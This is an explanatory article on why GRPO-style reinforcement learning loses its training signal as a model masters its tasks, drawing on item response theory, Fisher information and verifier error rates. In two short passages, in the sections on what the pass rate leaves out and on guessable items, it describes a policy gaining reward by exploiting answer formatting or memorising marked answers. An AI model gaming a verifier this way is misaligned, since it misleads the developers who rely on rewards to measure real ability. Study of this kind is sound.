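# Keeping Reward Signals Informative as Policies Master Their Training Tasks

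## Why does a reward stop teaching a model that has mastered its tasks?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use it to teach mathematics, programming and other kinds of reasoning, usually with a fixed set of tasks called the task pool. As the model improves, it solves more of these tasks on every attempt, and those tasks stop changing it. This happens because the most common training algorithms adjust the model using differences in score between attempts at the same task, and attempts that all succeed have the same score.

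Psychometricians, who study the testing of people, have long worked on the similar problem of tests so easy that everyone gets full marks. Much of their vocabulary also applies to training.

### One problem, eight attempts

Reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, traces the term to Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the approach. Most open reasoning models are now trained this way. The method was first used for mathematics and code, and according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), it has since spread to tasks that a judge model grades against a rubric.

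Suppose a model is given this arithmetic problem: a café buys 7 crates of 12 bottles and uses 59 bottles, so how many remain? The policy, which is the model at its current point in training, writes out a solution. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so a second attempt usually reads differently. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A verifier then extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one, 25. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. For other tasks, the verifier may be a compiler, unit tests or a proof checker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, also counts learned judge models as verifiers.

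A reward of 1 means little without a standard of comparison. If the policy nearly always solves the café problem, one more success is no news. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward that the policy should expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy makes several rollouts at the same task, and their average reward serves as the standard. These rollouts form a group. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

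A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the rewards in its group. The training software multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, which is the direction to move the policy's parameters to make that rollout more likely. A positive advantage therefore makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the basic form of GRPO, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is treated the same as the useful steps.

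Suppose seven of eight rollouts answer 25 and one makes a subtraction error and answers 35. The mean reward is 0.875, and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), or about 0.33 (dividing by eight, not seven, when averaging the squares). Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.875) / 0.33 = +0.38, and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.875) / 0.33 = −2.65. The eight advantages sum to zero. Most of the policy's update from this group concerns the subtraction error. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the wrong rollout's advantage is so large because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small in a nearly uniform group.

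Suppose all eight rollouts answer 25. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage comes out as zero. The solutions may differ greatly, and one may even have reached 25 through two errors that cancelled out, but these differences don't affect the update.

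### When every attempt gets the same reward

A group is uniform when every rollout in it gets the same reward. Eight failures form a uniform group just as eight successes do. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is again zero. Rewards therefore contribute nothing to the update when a task is far too hard or far too easy for the policy. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss of signal at both extremes but uses the term "reward saturation" only for the all-correct case. Some training programs discard uniform groups. If the groups stay in the batch, only a separate penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself still acts on them.

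Binary rewards make such ties common, especially in groups as small as eight. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a learned reward model, whose real-valued scores seldom tie across a whole group.

The likelihood of a tie depends on the task's pass rate, the probability that the current policy solves it in one rollout. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) calls a problem saturated when this probability is close to 1. The policy can still fail at a saturated task, but those failures rarely appear in training. At a pass rate of 0.95, the policy fails one time in twenty, yet all eight rollouts in a group are correct about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

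Kim and colleagues measured saturation in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They drew 128 rollouts on each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The model never failed on 2,455 of them and failed between one and seven times on another 2,147. By the researchers' cutoff, both groups were saturated, and together they made up about 61% of the pool. Ordinary training on the 2,147 problems raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks only from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training on the same number of problems with pass rates near one half raised it to 44.0%. Those problems came from a different and harder collection, so content as well as pass rate may account for some of the gap.

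Yang and colleagues got more mixed results when they trained two models with ordinary GRPO on only the problems that the starting model had solved in all eight rollouts. The average over eight benchmarks barely rose for the smaller model, from 28.15 to 28.93, but rose from 35.76 to 38.74 for the larger one. The models probably improved because eight successes do not prove a pass rate of 1. Some of the selected problems will have produced a failure in a later group, which allowed a usable update.

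Training pushes tasks toward this state. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains that each update tends to reinforce correct rollouts and suppress wrong ones. This raises the pass rate of the task that produced the rollouts. Tasks also share the model's parameters, so training on one can raise the pass rate of another. A task may therefore start with groups in which every rollout fails, move to mixed groups, which are the only ones that drive learning, and finish with groups in which every rollout succeeds.

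Many tasks never go from unsolved to mastered. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a small model found no correct answer in 64 rollouts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems, and most of these provided no signal throughout training. Other tasks provide a signal intermittently. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 156 hard problems through five training runs with groups of eight rollouts. These problems contributed to an average of only 2.14 updates each per run, compared with 5.26 for easy problems, but every one contributed in at least one run. A task whose rollouts all receive the same reward at one training step may therefore produce mixed rewards the next time it is sampled.

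The share of uniform groups can rise over a training run. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in a run on MATH with groups of eight, it rose from 53.6% in the early stage to 61.8% in the late stage. These figures count both all-correct and all-wrong groups, so the rise alone does not prove that mastery caused it. The share also doesn't always rise. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) covers two short runs of a one-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic, in which accuracy more than doubled, to about one half. The part of the batch that carried a gradient shrank from 184 of 256 to 144 in one run and grew from 112 to 168 in the other. However, single batches are noisy, and a model that solves half its problems is still some way from mastering them.

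### A school test that everyone passes

If a teacher gives a class of fourteen-year-olds ten sums like 6 + 7 and everyone gets all ten right, the teacher can't use the scores to tell the best mathematician from the weakest. The same test would have sorted a class of six-year-olds quite well, because whether a test is too easy depends on who takes it.

Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical models that makes this precise. It calls each question an item, and it gives the probability of a correct answer as a function of two kinds of quantity, one belonging to the person and the other to the item. The person's quantity is ability, written θ, which no one observes directly. The item's main quantity is difficulty, written b. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* defines it as the ability at which half of the respondents answer correctly. The simplest curve, due to the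 Danish statistician Georg Rasch, needs nothing else:

P = σ(θ − b)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance of success depends only on how far the person's ability is above or below the item's difficulty. It is 0.5 when the two are equal, 0.73 when ability is one unit higher, and 0.95 when ability is three units higher.

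Items also differ in how sharply they separate people. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, written a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

A larger a makes the curve steeper around b, where its slope is a/4. The Rasch model is the special case in which a equals 1 for every item. An example from the Iowa Reading Research Center (2020) has a = 1.5 and b = 1. A pupil one unit above that difficulty passes with probability 0.82 and a pupil one unit below passes with probability 0.18, compared with 0.73 and 0.27 for a Rasch item of the same difficulty. Neither formula accounts for lucky guesses or careless slips, or sets a natural zero for θ. Testers conventionally set zero at the average θ of the group they used to calibrate the items.

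Every one of these curves is almost flat far above b. The ten sums went wrong because the pupils, though they differ in θ, are all in this flat region, where the pass probability is nearly 1. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, define a ceiling effect as what happens when a scale is too easy and a substantial share of people get the maximum score. Anyone whose true score is above the maximum receives the maximum. Statisticians call this censoring, where the data show only that a value lies at or beyond some limit. Wang and Li distinguish it from a real limit on performance, where the top score is the most a person can do and is therefore their true score.

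Better scoring of the same answers does not restore the lost distinctions. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, simulated examinees with the two-parameter model, kept the items fixed and raised the average ability by three units. Perfect scores rose from 0.2% of examinees to 24.7%. Among the top fifth, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability fell from 0.545 to 0.276. A new scale with a fixed upper end, which Choi had hoped would do better in this group, did no better than ordinary IRT. Examinees with perfect scores have identical response patterns, so no model can separate them.

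Researchers already apply these curves to language models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), for instance, treats the models as test takers and the benchmark questions as items. In training, the policy replaces the pupil and a task replaces the item.

### Two different ceilings

The word "ceiling" now refers to two problems. The first is that a test can no longer distinguish between models, or between versions of one model over time, once they all reach the maximum score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey that found signs of this in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Reaching the maximum doesn't harm the ability being tested. *The Harris hip score*, a review of a questionnaire for hip patients, describes the same effect in people, since a patient may keep improving while their score stays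 the same.

With language models, the written solutions can still show some of the differences in ability that perfect scores hide. The benchmark researchers gave judge models only correct transcripts, in pairs, and used the verdicts to predict how well the models that wrote them would do on harder items. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every model had the same average ability. The method did not work everywhere, and judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underrated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

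The other loss is a loss of learning. Under RLVR, a policy learns by comparing the rewards of several of its own rollouts on the same task. When those rewards tie, the update has nothing to compare, so the policy doesn't improve. A ceiling on a classroom test hardly affects a pupil's learning, because the pupil learns from lessons and the test only fails to record further improvement.

An item can distinguish between models but give them almost no training signal, or do the reverse. For example, on an item with a = 2 and b = 0, a model with ability −3 passes with probability 0.0025 and a model with ability 3 passes with probability 0.9975, so a single attempt from each will almost certainly show which is stronger. The same item provides almost no training signal for either model, because all eight attempts in a group get the same reward about 98% of the time. Conversely, if a true-or-false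 question is so badly worded that every model guesses, nearly all groups are mixed and the advantages are large, but the answers carry no Fisher information, the psychometric measure of how much a response narrows the estimate of ability. GRPO still updates the policy on such a question, even though the rewards reflect only luck.

The ceiling on a single task is also real in one sense. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so a policy that always solves the café problem has reached the limit on that problem, like the performers whom Wang and Li distinguish from ceiling effects. But developers seldom care about the problem itself. They train on it to raise θ, the ability that also determines success on problems outside the pool, and θ has no such limit.

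## How does the learning signal depend on the pass rate?

A policy can still learn from a task that it solves 95% or even 99% of the time, but it learns more slowly. The slowdown depends on the pass rate, the group size, and one step in the advantage formula.

### From one reward to a group

Write p for the pass rate. A rollout earns 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average reward is p. A success is 1 − p above this average and a failure is p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

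p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is highest at p = 0.5, at 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9, 0.0475 at 0.95 and 0.0099 at 0.99. It is symmetric around p = 0.5, so a task the policy solves 5% of the time has the same variance as one it solves 95% of the time.

Suppose a policy has a single parameter x, which sets the pass rate through the S-shaped curve of item response theory, p = σ(x). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so the same small step in x raises the pass rate about five times as much at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.95, where the curve is flatter.

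The training software never observes p. It sees only a group of N rollouts, which are all correct with probability pᴺ and all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The group is mixed, and so produces an update, with probability

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Pass rate | Mixed groups, N = 8 | Mixed groups, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 81% |
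| 0.99 | 8% | 28% |

At a pass rate of 0.95, most groups of eight rollouts have identical outcomes, while most groups of 32 contain both passes and failures. The ceiling therefore depends on group size as well as on the task. Kim and colleagues set their saturation cutoff at 15/16 because they trained with groups of 16, and above that pass rate such a group contains fewer than one failure on average. With groups of 64, the same rule would put the cutoff at 63/64.

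Larger groups don't reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a failure. At a pass rate of 0.95, one rollout in 20 fails on average regardless of group size, so four groups of eight are as likely as one group of 32 to contain at least one failure (about 81%). The larger group makes more use of a failure because it compares that failure with all the other rollouts, whereas any group of eight with no failures contributes nothing. But using 32 rollouts on one task leaves fewer for other tasks.

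### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, still subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Omitting this division affects how fast the signal fades as the policy nears mastery of a task.

Suppose k of the N rollouts succeed. Without division by the standard deviation, the squared advantages sum to k(N − k)/N. In a group of eight, that is 2 for an even split and 0.875 for seven successes and one failure. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the sum N for every mixed group. In the café example from the previous section, the seven advantages of +0.38 contribute 1 to the sum and the single advantage of −2.65 contributes 7, for a total of 8. An even split gives eight advantages of +1 or −1, whose squares also sum to 8.

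*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this that includes the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator. In its formula, the total shrinks to zero as the standard deviation does. With rewards of only 0 or 1, however, the smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.33, far larger than the constant, so the total is either almost exactly 8 or zero. By this measure, the signal from a nearly solved task fades under GRPO because mixed groups become rare. At a pass rate of 0.95, about 34% of groups are mixed, so the average total is 8 × 0.34, or about 2.7.

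Without the division, mixed groups become rare and also carry smaller advantages. The product k(N − k) counts the pairs made up of one success and one failure. A group contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each has a probability of 2p(1 − p) of being such a pair. The expected count is therefore N(N − 1)p(1 − p), a result that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, also derive. Dividing by N gives the expected total of squared advantages:

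(N − 1)p(1 − p)

For groups of eight, the learning signal without division by the group's standard deviation is 1.75 at a pass rate of 0.5, where it is largest, 0.33 at 0.95 and 0.07 at 0.99. A task with a pass rate of 0.95 therefore keeps 19% of the maximum signal, and one at 0.99 keeps 4%. With the division, they keep 34% and 8%.

Squared advantages measure the total weight on the rollouts, not how far the policy moves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact expression for the movement. Both GRPO and Dr. GRPO scale the difference between the average gradient of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones. GRPO multiplies this difference by the group's standard deviation, and Dr. GRPO multiplies it by the variance. For the same difference, a group with seven successes moves the policy about two thirds as far as an even split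 under GRPO, and 44% as far under Dr. GRPO.

Bay and Yearick also calculated how closely a group of a given size approaches the average update from an infinitely large group, using a one-parameter policy. A group of eight rollouts gives 93% of that update at a pass rate of 0.5 but only 54% at 0.95. Reaching 95% of it takes 11 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5 and 69 at 0.95.

The division also changes what training maximizes. Without it, training maximizes the average pass rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that with the division and large groups, training maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p) instead. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.95. Raising a pass rate from 95% to 96% therefore increases GRPO's objective more than twice as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. For the one-parameter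 policy, this partly offsets the flatness of the S-shaped curve. Multiplying the two slopes gives √(p(1 − p)), the same weight that Kim and colleagues derive for each question under GRPO. Their own experiments used Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, and this may be one reason the model learned so little from their saturated problems.

It isn't clear that either objective is better. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain average, and note that a policy that solves every task perfectly would maximize both. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* compares the two in 80-step runs on school arithmetic. Dropping both the division and GRPO's adjustment for response length gave accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 with two random seeds, compared with 0.526 for the standard method. That gap is about as large as the difference between seeds. The model was also still failing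 nearly half its problems, so the runs hardly tested pass rates near 1, where the choice should matter more.

Discarding uniform groups introduces its own distortion, which *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses. At a true pass rate of 0.95, mixed groups of eight rollouts have an average pass rate of only about 0.85, so successes in these groups get too much credit and failures too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it. The error applies to individual rollouts in the groups that remain. If uniform groups instead stay in the average as zeros and advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, then by Bay and Yearick's algebra the expected update points in the right direction, with its size multiplied by (N − 1)/N.

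### The case for a pass rate of one half

Zhu and colleagues use four criteria to argue that binary rewards are most informative at a pass rate of 50%. Reward entropy measures how unpredictable a single reward is. Group survival is the probability that a group contains both passes and failures. Advantage energy is the average squared advantage when each rollout's reward is measured against the mean reward of the others in its group. The pair count, k(N − k), is the number of pairs of one pass and one failure in a group of N rollouts with k passes. The table gives each measure as a share of its maximum, for groups of eight.

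| Criterion | Pass rate 6/8 | Pass rate 7/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward entropy | 81% | 54% |
| Group survival | 91% | 66% |
| Advantage energy | 75% | 44% |
| Pair count | 75% | 44% |

The four criteria's agreement on a 50% pass rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Advantage energy is the pair count divided by a constant, and all four criteria treat successes and failures symmetrically, so a single peak has to fall in the middle. The peak is also broad, since a group of eight with three or five successes still has 94% of the maximum number of pairs. Zhu and colleagues, who use the criteria to justify steering groups toward 50%, say they have not shown that a whole curriculum should stay there.

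*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) considers training with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under this penalty comes from multiplying the starting probability of each rollout by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Correct rollouts all become more likely by the same factor. If every rollout is correct, or every rollout is wrong, the rescaling cancels the multiplication, so the starting policy is already the best one.

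Their proposition concerns the distance between the starting policy and the best one, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It states that

KL divergence ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The right-hand side is largest at p = 0.5, and Bae and colleagues conclude that policies learn most from tasks of medium difficulty. They treat each task separately, assume rewards of 0 or 1, and let the policy take any distribution over rollouts. In the proof, they also assume a heavy penalty (1/β much smaller than 1) and drop the higher-order terms.

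That last assumption matters a lot. The exact divergence is log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. At β = 1 and p = 0.5 it equals 0.120, slightly below the proposition's minimum of 0.125, so that bound is only approximate. With a lighter penalty, the peak moves to lower pass rates. At β = 0.1, the exact divergence is 6.7 at a pass rate of 0.1, 4.3 at 0.5 and 0.45 at 0.95, so a policy that rarely succeeds has much more probability to move than one that succeeds half the time. Some training recipes, including those of Kim and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, have no such penalty.

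The mathematics is therefore a good reason to expect little learning from nearly solved tasks, but a weaker reason to treat 50% as the best pass rate. The case for medium difficulty rests more on training experiments, including those that Bae and colleagues ran alongside the proof.

### How much of a batch is lost

Training software already calculates the standard deviation of every group, so counting the uniform ones takes no extra work. He et al. call the share of uniform groups in a batch the Advantage Collapse Rate. In GRPO runs on medium-difficulty mathematics problems, it averaged between 28% and 45% for six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Loss and accuracy curves can look stable even when this many groups are uniform. Bay and Yearick got a similar figure without training a model, by applying the mixed-group formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math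 collection. They found that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform.

He and colleagues also tested whether the rate of uniform groups predicts how well training will go. They varied model size, problem difficulty and group size across 245 setups, and compared the average rate over the first 100 steps with final accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. The correlation was −0.785, and the early rate accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. A high early rate is therefore a useful warning sign, but the correlation doesn't prove that uniform groups caused the poor results. Larger models tended to have fewer uniform groups, and they would probably have scored higher anyway.

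The rate also combines groups where the task was too hard with groups where it was too easy. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues found that 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. Mastery therefore accounted for less than two fifths of the loss, and easier tasks would have helped with the rest.

The distribution of pass rates can shift during training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, the share of groups with seven or eight successes out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3% as a 7-billion-parameter model made 20 passes through the MATH training problems. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes a similar change in models that learn to operate phone apps. Before training, groups varied widely in their average reward and standard deviation. Afterwards, many groups had almost no spread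 in reward, especially those with an average close to 1.

### When one success in many attempts is enough

So far, a better policy has meant one that succeeds more often on a single attempt. Researchers also use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. With a large k, it indicates which problems a model can solve at all, but it also saturates at much lower pass rates than with a small k. At a pass rate p of only 1.8%, a policy has a 99% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Pass@k increases with p at a rate of k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, which shrinks very quickly as p grows.

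*Understanding Diversity Collapse* considers a group with one success in eight attempts. If the true pass rate is 1/8, the probability of failing 256 attempts in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The policy therefore has almost no room to improve its pass@256 on this task, even though it fails seven out of eight attempts on average.

A single success in a group of eight may be luck. At a true pass rate of 1%, a group of eight contains at least one success about 8% of the time, and pass@256 is about 92%, which leaves some room for improvement. The researchers account for this by first assuming that all pass rates are equally likely, then averaging the benefit over the pass rates that could have produced the observed group. The expected benefit is 8.73 for a group with no successes, 0.27 for a group with one, and below 0.01 for any group with more. Groups with no successes account for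 about 97% of the total, but GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

Training only on groups in which every attempt fails is possible if failures earn −1 and the software doesn't subtract the group average. Each update then makes the sampled wrong answers less likely. In experiments, this raised pass@256 above the starting model's level on two benchmarks. Ordinary training instead lowered pass@256, from 75.2% to 70.6% on two harder benchmarks between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, while average single-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. A task with a pass rate of one half is therefore almost useless for extending the range of problems the model can solve, even though it is close to ideal for improving single-attempt accuracy.

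### What the pass rate leaves out

The pass rate affects the size of an update, but the direction depends on how the correct and wrong rollouts differ. Suppose again that seven of eight attempts at the café problem succeed. If the eighth contains a subtraction error, the update discourages that error. If it reaches 25 but puts the answer where the verifier doesn't check, the update teaches formatting. The advantages are identical in both cases. The second case occurs in practice. When *Understanding Diversity Collapse* accepted a correct answer in any of a response's answer boxes, the untrained model's scores rose on every benchmark the paper used.

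A higher pass rate on the training tasks may also not carry over to other tasks. In the same study, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1% after the fifth pass through the data, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed at around 72%. Mixed groups still produced updates, but these no longer improved held-out accuracy.

Finally, the formulas ignore the computation needed to generate rollouts, and the policy has to generate every rollout before the software can tell whether the group is mixed. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks with their baseline method, each step sampled 64 groups and took about 27 minutes on 32 GPUs, but on average only 25.9 of the groups were usable. Replacing the unusable groups takes even more computation. In a test by He and colleagues, sampling new tasks until the batch was full of mixed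 groups increased the computation for rollouts by 80%.

Rollouts also vary greatly in length, so the task with the most signal per group isn't always the best use of computing time. Under GRPO with groups of eight, a task with a pass rate of 0.95 gives about a third as much signal, measured by squared advantages, as one with a pass rate of 0.5. If rollouts on the nearly solved task take less than a third as long to compute, that task gives more signal for the same computing time.

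## What do difficulty, discrimination and information reveal about a task pool?

A pass rate describes how one policy does on one task at one moment. A task that the policy solves half the time may saturate within a few updates or stay useful for the rest of the run, and a developer can't tell which from the pass rate alone. Item response theory models the pass rate using the policy's ability θ and the task's difficulty b and discrimination a. With good estimates of all three, a developer could predict how much signal a pool will give a stronger policy. Good estimates are hard to get, though, because psychometricians designed the theory for many people taking a fixed test, and training has one policy that changes as it works through the tasks.

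### The information curve of a pool

For an item with only two outcomes, the Fisher information that one response gives about θ is the squared slope of the pass-probability curve divided by the variance of the response:

I(θ) = slope² / [P(1 − P)]

A steep slope helps because a small difference in ability then makes a large difference to the pass probability. Variance hurts because luck can hide that difference. In the two-parameter model the slope is aP(1 − P), so the formula becomes

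I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

Information peaks where θ = b. There P is 0.5 and the information is a²/4, so doubling the discrimination quadruples the peak.

If responses are independent once θ is fixed, the information of the items adds up. The sum, plotted against θ, is the pool's information curve, and one divided by its square root is roughly the standard error of the ability estimate. A hundred Rasch items of equal difficulty give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2 for someone whose ability matches that difficulty. For someone three units above it, the total is 4.5 and the standard error is 0.47. Kim, Ahn and Min (2025), in *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing*, proved that, for small margins of error, always asking the most informative question at the current estimate of θ is as good in the long run as any consistent method can be. With a logistic curve,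 the most informative question is the one the person has a 50% chance of passing.

In the Rasch model, discrimination a equals 1, so an item's information is P(1 − P), which is also the variance of a reward of 0 or 1. If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, the expected sum of their squares in a group of N rollouts is (N − 1)P(1 − P), or N − 1 times the Rasch information. A filter that keeps half-solved tasks therefore picks the same items as a test built for maximum information.

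When tasks differ in discrimination, the test designer and the filter can select different tasks. A task with a = 2 and a pass rate of 0.8 has an information of 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, while a task with a = 1 and a pass rate of 0.5 has only 0.25. The test designer would select the first task and the filter the second.

Papers on training also use the term "Fisher information", but for a different quantity, which measures how sensitive the distribution of rollouts is to small changes in the policy's weights. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, derive a limit of p(1 − p)/(2β) on how much one update can lower the training loss on a task, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. *Prompt replay* (2026) also derives a limit proportional to the reward variance. Both derivations involve this Fisher information, and *Prompt replay* has to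 assume that it is unrelated to the size of the advantages.

The two meanings coincide only for an imaginary policy whose single parameter is θ. Such a policy reaches Li and colleagues' limit exactly. They divide the squared slope, a²P²(1 − P)², by the information, a²P(1 − P), which leaves P(1 − P), so the discrimination, a, cancels out. A task with higher discrimination therefore measures this policy better without raising the limit on what the policy can learn from it.

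### Why sharp tasks saturate abruptly

The table compares two items of difficulty 0, one with a = 1 and the other with a = 2. It gives their information at four levels of ability, along with the share of groups of eight rollouts that would contain both passes and failures.

| Ability θ | Information, a = 1 | Information, a = 2 | Mixed groups, a = 1 | Mixed groups, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 99% | 99% |
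| 1 | 0.197 | 0.420 | 92% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 64% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 32% | 2% |

At θ = 0 the sharper item is four times as informative, but above about θ = 1.7 it is less informative. Its mixed groups also disappear sooner. A policy has to gain 2.94/a units of ability to raise its pass rate from 0.5 to 0.95 on an item with discrimination a. If every task in a pool had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 4, the whole pool would go from half solved to nearly solved within three quarters of a unit, so training on it would seem to work well and then stall.

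Spreading out the difficulties prevents this but lowers the information at the ability level where the items were concentrated. The total area under an item's information curve equals its discrimination, a, whatever its difficulty, so spreading moves information between ability levels without adding any. A hundred items with a = 2 and b = 0 have a combined information of 100 at θ = 0 and only 7 at θ = 2. If their difficulties are spread evenly from −3 to 3, the totals are about 33 and 29.

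The area under the reward-variance curve is 1/a. As a policy goes from far below a task's difficulty to far above it, a sharp task therefore produces less total reward variance, although it gives more information about the policy. A pool of sharp tasks thus needs a wider range of difficulties to last through a run. The lower total variance doesn't make sharp tasks worse for training, because the same gain in θ raises their pass rates faster.

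Even a hard task pool can have gaps in the range of abilities it measures well. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 29 language models' answers on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. On the 428 questions that at least one model got right, average accuracy was only 17%. Yet the information curve dropped sharply above θ = 0, where the strongest models were. Engineering questions had the highest median difficulty and the lowest median discrimination, 0.77, compared with 2.63 for computer science. An item with a discrimination of 2.63 gives about 12 times as much information at its peak as an item with a discrimination of 0.77. The exact position of the pool's information peak is uncertain because it moved when the researchers restarted the fit from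 different random values.

A small share of items may also supply most of a pool's information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found this on three of the safety benchmarks it analysed, where the vast majority of items gave almost no information about a model of median ability. On another benchmark, SimpleSafety, information was spread more evenly. The number of tasks in a pool is therefore a poor guide to how long the pool will stay informative.

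### Mixed groups that carry no information

The two-parameter curve runs from 0 to 1, but some tasks have a pass rate that never gets close to one of these limits. The three-parameter model adds a floor c, the chance that even a very weak test-taker passes by guessing. The four-parameter model also adds an upper limit d, which is below 1 if even the strongest sometimes slip:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

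Information is still the squared slope divided by the variance, which gives

I(θ) = a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / [(d − c)²P(1 − P)]

When c = 0 and d = 1, this reduces to the earlier formula. Near either limit, the curve flattens and the information approaches zero. The variance of the reward can stay above zero there, because it depends only on P.

The true-or-false question described earlier, which every model guesses, has the highest possible reward variance, so a filter that looks for half-solved tasks would rank it first even though it provides zero information. Training on it repeatedly could still teach the policy which answer is marked correct, which would raise the pass rate without raising θ.

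Guessing also raises the most informative pass rate on sound questions. With d = 1, information peaks at a pass rate of (1 + √(1 + 8c))/4. This is 50% when guessing is impossible, 68% for a question with four equally tempting options and 81% for a true-or-false question. A true-or-false question with a pass rate of 50% provides no information about ability, however well written it is.

Slips, where the verifier rejects a right answer, distort the signal on tasks the policy has mastered. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of right answers at random, so that d = 0.9. A policy that always answers correctly then has a measured pass rate of 0.9, and 57% of its groups of eight are mixed, so the task never looks saturated even though the policy has nothing left to learn from it. Every failure in those groups is a right answer. If a group has exactly one, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage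 of −2.65, as it would for a real mistake. These updates cancel out on average, but they add noise and take up space in the batch.

A verifier error rate of 10% is realistic. *Checking the Checkers* cites a rule-based verifier that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a mathematics benchmark and accepted no wrong ones. On the same benchmark, a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In the four-parameter model, the language model's error rates correspond to a floor of about 0.34 and an upper limit of about 0.84.

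The gap between the limits, d − c, also appears in the theory of noisy rewards as J, the rate of accepting right answers minus the rate of accepting wrong ones. Random verifier errors multiply the average difference in reward between right and wrong rollouts by J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that training with GRPO moves toward correct solutions when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and moves toward wrong solutions when J is negative. On a mastered task, however, even a high J can't help, because no wrong rollouts remain to learn from.

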